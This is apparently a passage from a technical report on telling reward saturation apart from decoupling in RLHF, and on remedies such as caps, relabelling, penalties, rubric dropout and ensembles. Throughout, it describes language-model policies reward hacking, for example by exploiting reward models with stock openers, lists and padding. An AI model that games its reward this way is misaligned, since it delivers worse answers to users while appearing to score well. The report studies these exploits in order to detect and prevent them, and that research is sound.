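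Withdrawing reward above a bound differs from capping it, because responses above the bound then score lower than those just below it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model a bonus when the likelihood of its response fell within a chosen range. Rated quality went from 3.98 before training to 4.01. Without the upper limit, likelihood increased but quality fell to 3.51. This method works only if the developer knows the point above which increases in the rewarded measure mean lower quality.

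Shaping can also change how responses rank when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores have equal sums. With log-sigmoids, the first response gets log(0.9 × 0.9) = log 0.81 and the second gets log(0.45 × 0.99) ≈ log 0.45, so the balanced response ranks higher. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that summing log-sigmoids improved best-of-n with up to 191 responses. The gain came from combining the two goals better, so it isn't evidence that high scores on either had decoupled.

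### Where to put the bound

A bound that is too low stops the policy from improving while better responses are within reach, and one that is too high has no effect. The right level varies with the prompts. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one reward model to score the preferred responses in several public datasets. The average score was 17.06 on prompts from the Arena chatbot comparisons and −4.23 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. A fixed cap at 5 would give most Arena responses the same reward and leave most HH-RLHF rewards unchanged. Setting the bound relative to the score of a reference response to the same prompt avoids this, and Fu and colleagues found that a single reference response worked about as well as ten.

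A developer can also measure where the score stops being informative. Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid's value with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the sigmoid reached about 0.8, where the score is 1.4 points above the reference, and the relationship weakened beyond that. At 0.8, a small increase in score still adds about two-thirds as much reward as it does at the reference, so bending the reward earlier might have worked better for this reward model.

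Another method finds the turning point by training past it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes training several policies with no KL penalty, recording the proxy score at which each one's gold score starts to fall, and using the lowest as the limit. This requires a measure of true value during the trial runs, and the limit may not carry over to a different policy, which can reach the same proxy score by other means.

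The best shape for the reward also depends on how people will use the policy. *InfAlign* (2024) considers a policy that answers each prompt four times, with a selector keeping the best answer. Such a policy benefits more from some excellent responses than from consistently good ones. The best rewards in the paper's tests were steeper at the top, which is the opposite of a cap. With x as the response's percentile, exp(10x) did almost as well as the best transformation and better than x or log x. Steepening the reward this way makes sense only if it ranks its highest-scoring responses correctly.

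A cap does harm when rare, extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward introduces an error that the raw reward didn't have, because the agent then has no incentive to make huge gains larger or huge losses smaller.

### Three explanations for a gain

If true value improves after a developer caps or bends the reward, this suggests that high scores had decoupled from true value and that the shaped reward stopped training from pushing the policy towards them. Results from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues support this explanation. Policies trained on the raw score increasingly formatted helpful answers as lists and responded to sensitive questions with advice to consult a professional. The transformed reward made both shortcuts much less common.

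The gain can also come from shifting training effort to low-scoring prompts. Suppose training can raise the score on one prompt from 4 to 6 points above the reference, or on another from 2 points below the reference to level with it. Both improvements add 2 points to the raw score, but under the log-sigmoid the first adds 0.016 and the second 1.43, about 90 times as much. If the first prompt had saturated, favouring the second is a better use of training even if the reward model ranks every response correctly, so a gain from bending the reward is compatible with saturation. In the experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, the transformed reward produced fewer very low scores as well as fewer very high ones at equal KL, so both explanations may have contributed.

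A third possibility is that bounding the reward helps by making the critic more stable. As raw scores climb during training, the critic's targets keep moving, and its errors feed into the policy's updates. A sigmoid keeps the final reward between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was smaller and more stable with the sigmoid, but a smaller loss alone proves little, since dividing every reward by ten cuts a squared error a hundredfold. They also prove that the variance of the total future reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.999, which gives a limit of a million, too high to explain the stability they saw.

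Their GRPO results are better evidence, because the sigmoid usually made little difference without a critic. Chang and colleagues used GRPO in the final stage of a large training project to optimise a raw, uncapped score with a length penalty. The win rate on hard prompts in a benchmark judged by another model rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and the instruction-following and mathematics scores they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. They did not test a capped version, and they put this stage last partly to limit how long the policy trained against a reward it could exploit.

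GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation could also hide the benefit of shaping, because it undoes much of the sigmoid's compression. Take four responses to a prompt that score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes them into the range from 0.982 to 0.999. In PPO, such a prompt then counts for little beside prompts where rewards differ more. GRPO scales the differences back up:

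| Score above reference | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's value, raw score | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| GRPO's value, sigmoid | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

GRPO still pushes the policy strongly towards the highest score, and the prompt keeps its full influence. As well as removing the critic, GRPO therefore weakens the sigmoid's effect on decoupled high scores and on neglected prompts. Chang and colleagues give a more extreme example from another stage of training, in which a single success in a group of 16 gets a value of 3.75 whether it beat the failures by 1.0 or by 0.1. Without the division, their policy scored higher at every matched evaluation (55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7).

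A cleaner test would drop both the critic and the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting only the group's mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each response with the average of the others. This leave-one-out method still optimises the original reward. The division changes the objective. On a large set of mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, it raised very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

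Three comparisons can separate the explanations.

| Comparison | High scores have decoupled | Effort moved to neglected prompts | Critic became steadier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with and without a hard cap | Cap helps if higher scores mean worse responses | No difference | No difference |
| Where shaped training beats raw training | On prompts where the raw run scored far above the reference | On prompts where it scored below the reference | On both |
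| Shaped and raw rewards with leave-one-out training | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |

The best-of-n comparison takes the least compute, because it needs no training. The evaluator draws several responses to each prompt from a late checkpoint of the raw run, then selects one by the capped reward, breaking ties at random, and one by the uncapped reward. Independent judges compare the two selections. Every prompt gets the same number of draws and there is no critic, so if the capped selections are better, the ranking above the cap must be wrong. The test needs a hard cap, since a strictly increasing bend would select the same responses as the uncapped reward. If the cap makes no difference, the evaluator still needs to measure headroom, because the reward may rank high-scoring responses at random.

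The second comparison uses policies the developer has already trained, but it is less decisive. Each policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an improvement on one kind of prompt can spread to others.

Shaping also slows training, which can look like a gain. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when the starting policy's responses all earn similar rewards, both the signal and true value rise slowly. A shaped run may look better after 10,000 steps only because it has not yet reached the point where the raw run began to decline. A hard cap can stop progress on a prompt. If 90% of responses to a prompt exceed the cap, all eight rewards tie in 43% of groups of eight, and those groups provide no reward gradient for GRPO. Evaluators should therefore compare the runs at equal KL and compare their best checkpoints as well as their last.

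### Bounding the average is not enough

All of these methods bound the reward of each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the average instead can encourage the failure it is meant to prevent. Suppose one policy always scores 3 points above the reference. Another scores the same as the reference on 999 of 1,000 responses and 10,000 points above it on the remaining one, because of an error in the reward model.

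| | Always 3 | Rare score of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3 | 10 |
| Sigmoid of the average | 0.953 | 0.99995 |
| Average of the sigmoids | 0.953 | 0.5005 |

The second policy scores higher under the sigmoid of the average but far lower under the average of the sigmoids, because one response in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to that average.

When scores are heavy-tailed, bounding the average works worse with a KL penalty than without one. In the earlier example, a policy raised its average score by about 15 points while moving only 0.02 nats from the starting policy, without improving its ordinary responses. If the reference is the starting average, the sigmoid of the new average is almost exactly 1. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.004, so the policy scores 0.996 out of a maximum of 1. A policy that improved its ordinary responses could match that only by also staying within 0.02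 nats of the starting policy, and it could improve them very little within that limit.

The same problem can arise when a developer sets a target for the average score. Constrained training normally does this, using a limit like the turning point described above. The policy can reach the target with moderate scores on most responses or enormous scores on a few, and the average doesn't show which. Capping each response's score before averaging rules out the second possibility.

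## Repairing the reward and watching whether true value rises again

A cap only changes how much reward a high score brings, whereas a repair adds information about which high-scoring responses are good. Independent judges compare those responses again, and developers retrain the reward model on the verdicts and resume optimisation. If true value then rises from a plateau, the policy could have produced better responses but the old reward wasn't leading it to them, which is decoupling. The earlier tests estimate headroom by comparing responses. This one tries to use that headroom to train a better policy, so it is the strongest test and also the most expensive.

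### Running the test

1. Take high-scoring responses from several checkpoints around the plateau. Have judges who played no part in the original labelling compare them in pairs, and hold some of the comparisons back.
2. Retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
3. Train a control reward model on the old comparisons plus an equal number of new ones between ordinary responses.
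4. From one checkpoint at or before the peak, continue training three copies of the policy, one on each reward (old, control and repaired). Compare their true value at equal KL, using judges who did none of the labelling.

The copy trained on the old reward shows whether true value would have kept rising without the repair. The control shows whether any extra data would have helped, as it would if too few labels had caused the plateau. If the control and the repaired reward do equally well, the developer can buy whichever comparisons are cheaper.

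If true value does not rise under the repaired reward, the old reward may have saturated. But the new labels may also be wrong, the reward model may have failed to learn from them, or the policy may be unable to produce anything better. The comparisons held back in the first step show whether the reward model learned. Before any training, the evaluator can also use best-of-n sampling, drawing 64 responses per prompt, selecting one with the old reward and one with the repaired reward, and having judges compare the two. If the repaired reward selects better responses, there is room to improve, and if true value later fails to rise, the problem is with training.

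Wrong labels are a serious risk when a model does the labelling. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes rubric training for clinical consultation in which coverage rose by 5 points while appropriateness fell by 28. A judge from the same model family as the training reward measured a smaller drop. On nearly half of the physician-written criteria, that judge passed trained-model answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, up from about a quarter before training. New labels from such a judge would put many of the old errors back into the reward, and the lack of improvement in true value would look like saturation.

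### What repeated repair should gain

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the effect of relabelling in rounds. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d = √KL in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. One round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, so k rounds add up to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, the gain is βd log k. Relabelling therefore recovers part of the loss that β describes, which the paper attributes mostly to unfamiliar responses. It leaves the α term unchanged, so it does not recover what the policy loses to random noise in the score.

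With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score in a single round peaks at 0.90, when d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give a score of 2.14. If the total distance stays fixed, a second round adds 0.69βd to the score, a third adds another 0.41βd and a fourth another 0.29βd. The formula predicts these shrinking gains even when there is plenty of headroom, so they don't prove saturation.

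The formula assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, k rounds multiply the height of the peak by k. That growth cannot continue indefinitely on a task with a maximum quality, so the formula cannot predict saturation. On a task that is saturating, each new round would gain less over the same distance than the round before, however good its labels were.

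### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint each time. The gap between proxy and gold score narrowed with every round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies stayed above it. Pooling also increases the amount of data, but reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons were also substantially better than those from the first round, so the gain must come partly from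 labelling the kind of response that optimisation produces.

Gains shrank after the third round. Wolf and colleagues don't conclude that further gains were impossible, because the proxy still differed from the gold model at high KL. The policy was also small, so its own limits may have contributed.

The result of the relabelling test depends heavily on which policy training starts from. When each round continued from the previous round's final policy, the policy did not recover from over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its outputs had become less varied, so there were fewer differences between them for training to act on. A developer who repaired the reward and resumed from such a policy would see no rise and might wrongly conclude that the reward had saturated. This result also casts some doubt on the formula, which assumes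 that each round continues where the last one stopped. It is an imperfect test, though, because the formula also assumes short rounds, and these ran well past their peaks.

### Removing known exploits

A repair can be accurate but cover too little. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Over 200 steps the learned reward kept rising, while the score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

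They then added penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses and wrote at most one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A second model checked every response and subtracted 0.5 points for each penalty that applied. The MindEval score now peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, although the reward model's score late in training was 0.92, compared with 1.00 in the original run. True value was higher while the signal was lower, which means that the original run still had room to improve and its reward had decoupled. The model that wrote the penalties also judged MindEval, but the result held with a different judge, Kimi-K3, which gave final scores of 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without.

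Baldo and colleagues also tried to train the reward model to recognise the listed faults. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. Each new pair set a high-scoring response with none of the faults against one that had at least one fault. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, MindEval again rose and then fell while the signal climbed. Most of the exploits were new. Adding penalties to this run improved MindEval again, so the decline did not mean that the policy had run out of better responses.

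The new pairs trained the reward model to avoid rewarding known faults, but not to rank two faultless responses. Its accuracy on the standard test set barely changed (78.48% before, 78.61% after), so that test could not have shown whether the repair would hold up under optimisation.

### Rubrics refined on excellent responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had proved that the damage from ranking errors comes from errors among the best responses, so they repaired that part of the ranking directly. They started with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the prompts alone. To refine a rubric, they scored a pool of candidate answers, took the top two and asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them. The difference became a new or sharper criterion, and they repeated the process. On one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until the rubric required them to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis,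 which only one did.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on each version of the medical rubrics and measured its win rate against a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
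| Four pairs of excellent responses | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from a more diverse set of strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The second and third rows are the most informative to compare because both rubrics had one round of refinement, but only the one refined on excellent responses clearly helped. On pairs of strong responses, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 40.3% of the time, while the versions refined on four pairs agreed 48% to 49% of the time. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics ranked worse than chance, and some of the improvement may have come from breaking ties.

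GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the new criteria and the judge would share preferences. This rules out inaccurate labels as an explanation but may inflate the win rate. The HealthBench gain is firmer evidence, because physicians wrote its criteria. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The best rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

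The same repair may fail with an ordinary reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added 5,000 responses from stronger models to the training data of a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the retrained model did not guide the policy any better. Such a model can learn the stronger models' style instead of what makes their answers good. They note that other teams have succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million samples.

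Since the policy changes as it trains, some researchers repair the rubric throughout the run. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1 at every step. If the response had exploited a criterion, a judge rewrote that criterion or added a rule that set the reward to zero if a response broke it. Otherwise, the judge wrote a sharper criterion based on the most important difference in quality between the two answers. Of the methods tested on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, only this one kept raising the win rate against the reference answers throughout 300 steps. Gemini 3 Pro, which took no part in the repairs, judged the wins. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), adding criteria during training gained up to 8 percentage points over fixed rubrics written by people. Saturation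 was not the reason where a fixed rubric stopped helping in these experiments.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Other remedies constrain the policy without correcting the reward's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this distinction between its own method, which repairs a rubric before training, and methods that act during training.

*Rubric Dropout*, an example of restraint, ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step, with the same selection for every response to a prompt. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is ignored.

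In the medical run without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table compares this run and a similar science run with runs that used dropout.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
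| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but barely changed the peak. In science, even the best dropout run lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria led to a late score half a point lower than without dropout. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences in medicine could be due to chance. In every other domain and model size tested, dropout did at least as well as training without it.

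The peak hardly moved, possibly because dropout doesn't change which responses score higher on average. Hiding each criterion with probability f multiplies a response's average advantage over its group by 1 − f, before GRPO rescales it. But dropout also adds noise, especially when the advantage comes from a single criterion. Suppose f = 0.5 and two responses each have an advantage of 3 points under the full rubric. If the first gets all 3 points from one criterion, its advantage under dropout averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the second gets 0.25 points from each of 12 criteria, its average is also 1.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.43. Noisier rewards slow learning, so exploits of a single criterion should spread more slowly. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

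### Penalising distance from the starting policy

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, based on a formal definition of reward hacking. A signal is an r-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of r > 0 with true value on the behaviour of a base policy, here the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that signal has lower true value than the base policy.

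In one of the simulations, for example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten commutes. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving. But when a policy optimises average speed, the self-driving cars block the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone on the ramp waits.

This definition requires more than decoupling. In the weak-verifier medical run described earlier, the signal decoupled, but the policy ended with a better HealthBench score than it started with, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the run reward hacking.

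They prove a lower limit on the change in true value. With both changes measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) · [gain in signal − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average over the new policy's responses of (new probability / old probability) − 1. The limit leads to an objective of maximising the signal minus σ√(1 − r²) · √χ², where σ is the signal's standard deviation. The penalty is therefore heavier when the signal is less trustworthy.

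KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. This difference matters when rare responses have extremely high scores. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy gained 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats by making a one-in-10^12 response appear once in 1,000. Its χ² divergence is about a million, so √χ² is about 1,000. The scores in that example have a standard deviation σ of √0.75, and with r = 0.5 the factor √(1 − r²) is also √0.75. The penalty would therefore be about 0.75 × 1,000 = 750 points, far more than the 15 points gained.

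Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the idea by training against the worst case. Among all possible true rewards that have correlation r with the signal, they find the one under which the policy does worst, and maximise true value under that one. In the same units, the worst case is

r · (gain in signal) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in signal)²)

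The two limits are zero for the same policies, so both guarantee that the same policies match or beat the base policy. They differ in how much gain or loss they allow. Best-of-n shows how conservative both limits are. For n draws without repeats, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). In the table, scores are normally distributed, r = 0.5, and all changes are in standard deviations.

| | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
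|---|---|---|
| Gain in signal | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| Gain in true value if the two are jointly normal | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Lower limit, Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.09 | −1.13 |
| Worst case, Liu, Sun and Zheng | 0.10 | −0.88 |

A correlation of 0.5 guarantees that best-of-4 helps, but best-of-16 can still do serious harm. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.76 to guarantee that best-of-16 helps. A correlation measured on ordinary responses therefore gives little assurance that strong optimisation will help.

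In the language model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best setting of each penalty, it reached 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². Both penalties prevented the fall, and the difference between them is only about half the standard deviation between seeds with KL (0.27). As Liu, Sun and Zheng point out, Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the settings by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't normally do. The robust method avoids this by choosing the r with the best worst-case result. But the real correlation remains unknown, and Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that no principled way to choose r exists yet.

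### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses the average or the minimum. Averaging cancels only the errors the models don't share. If half the error variance is common to all of them, averaging five models leaves 60% of the variance and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reward models trained on the same data shared systematic errors on unfamiliar responses.

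Taking the minimum score is more cautious than averaging. If three models score a padded answer 4, 4 and 1 and a sound one 3, 3 and 3, both answers average 3, but the sound answer's minimum is two points higher. If all three models overrate padding, neither rule helps.

Wolf and colleagues tried ensembles of reward models from different rounds, each trained on different responses. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the ensemble's rewards did not significantly beat using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either the average or the minimum worked considerably better, and by the fourth round the results were close to those from pooling all the data. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that an ensemble raised true reward only slightly above the starting policy's.

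The remedies behave differently under saturation and decoupling.

| Remedy | If the reward has saturated | If the reward has decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| New labels for high-scoring responses | No gain | Can raise true value above its old peak, if the labels are accurate |
| Penalties or criteria added during training | Little gain, and some risk of punishing harmless habits | Can raise the peak, as long as a judge can recognise and describe the problem |
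| Rubric dropout | Little effect | Softens the decline but hardly moves the peak |
| χ² penalty or worst-case training | Stops needless drift | Limits the damage but may keep the policy from reaching better responses |
| Ensemble | No gain for the extra computing | Removes errors that the models don't share |

A restraint can therefore reveal decoupling if it prevents a fall in true value. If the restraint makes no difference, the reward may have saturated or may be ranking the best responses at random, and only repairing the reward can show which.

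### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical run, a software company trains a support assistant against a reward model. Outside judges compare each checkpoint with the starting policy on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal above starting policy | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Win rate | 50% | 59% | 64% | 65% | 64% |

The signal rises steadily while the win rate levels off from step 400. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the dip at the end is within the noise. Saturation and decoupling are both still possible.

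**Judge agreement.** The team takes 200 pairs of top-scoring responses, one pair per prompt, with clearly different scores. Two judges agree on 76% of pairs, but a judge agrees with the reward model on only 51%. By the formula given with the agreement test, the reward model picks the better response about 51% of the time. When engineers try out the advice, the responses that the judges prefer solve the problem 68% of the time and the others 55%. The differences therefore matter to customers, but the reward model barely detects them, which points to decoupling.

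To test a cap on the reward, the team draws 16 responses to each of 400 prompts from the step-800 policy. For each prompt, it selects one response by the ordinary score and one by a score capped at the 75th percentile, breaking ties at random. Judges prefer the capped selection 49% of the time, give or take 5 points. The reward model therefore seems to rank its highest-scoring responses roughly at random, not in reverse. Training with a cap would limit drift but wouldn't find the better responses.

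**Relabelling.** Engineers spend 1,000 hours comparing 6,000 pairs of high-scoring responses, at ten minutes per pair. Two engineers separately judge 300 pairs and agree on 85% of them. The repaired reward model picks the preferred response in 67% of the held-back comparisons, up from 51%. The team resumes from step 400, before any decline could have damaged the policy, and trains three copies to the same KL.

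| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Old reward model | 64% |
| With 6,000 extra comparisons of ordinary responses | 66% |
| With 6,000 extra comparisons of high-scoring responses | 73% |

The repaired reward gains nine points over the old one and seven over the control, both well beyond the measurement error. The old reward had decoupled from true value, and it lacked information about the best responses.

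The team adopts the repaired reward and trains until the win rate levels off again, at 74%. When it repeats the agreement test, the judges now agree on only 53% of top-scoring pairs, although they still catch 92% of planted errors. They don't reliably prefer versions that experts have revised, and responses from a stronger model win no more often than the policy's own. As far as these judges can tell, the reward has now saturated, so the team stops training.

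If the team had diagnosed saturation at the first plateau, it would have saved 1,000 hours of labelling but shipped an assistant with a win rate of 64% instead of 74%. Nobody would have had a reason to look again at a flat curve, so the mistake could have lasted as long as the product. Continuing to train on the old reward would have been even worse if that reward had later gone from ranking outputs at random to ranking worse ones above better ones.

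The opposite mistake, treating a saturated reward as decoupled, wastes the labelling and the three training runs. All three copies would have finished near 64%, and the team would have lost nothing more unless it responded to the flat result by buying more labels. If the team had mistaken random ranking for reversed ranking, it would have capped the reward, seen no improvement and perhaps concluded that nothing better was available.

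If the improvement would be worth five times the resources the full test uses, and the repair would succeed whenever the reward had decoupled, the test is worth running when the chance of decoupling exceeds 20%. The agreement test needs only a few hundred judgements, so the team can use it to estimate that chance before committing to the 1,000 hours.
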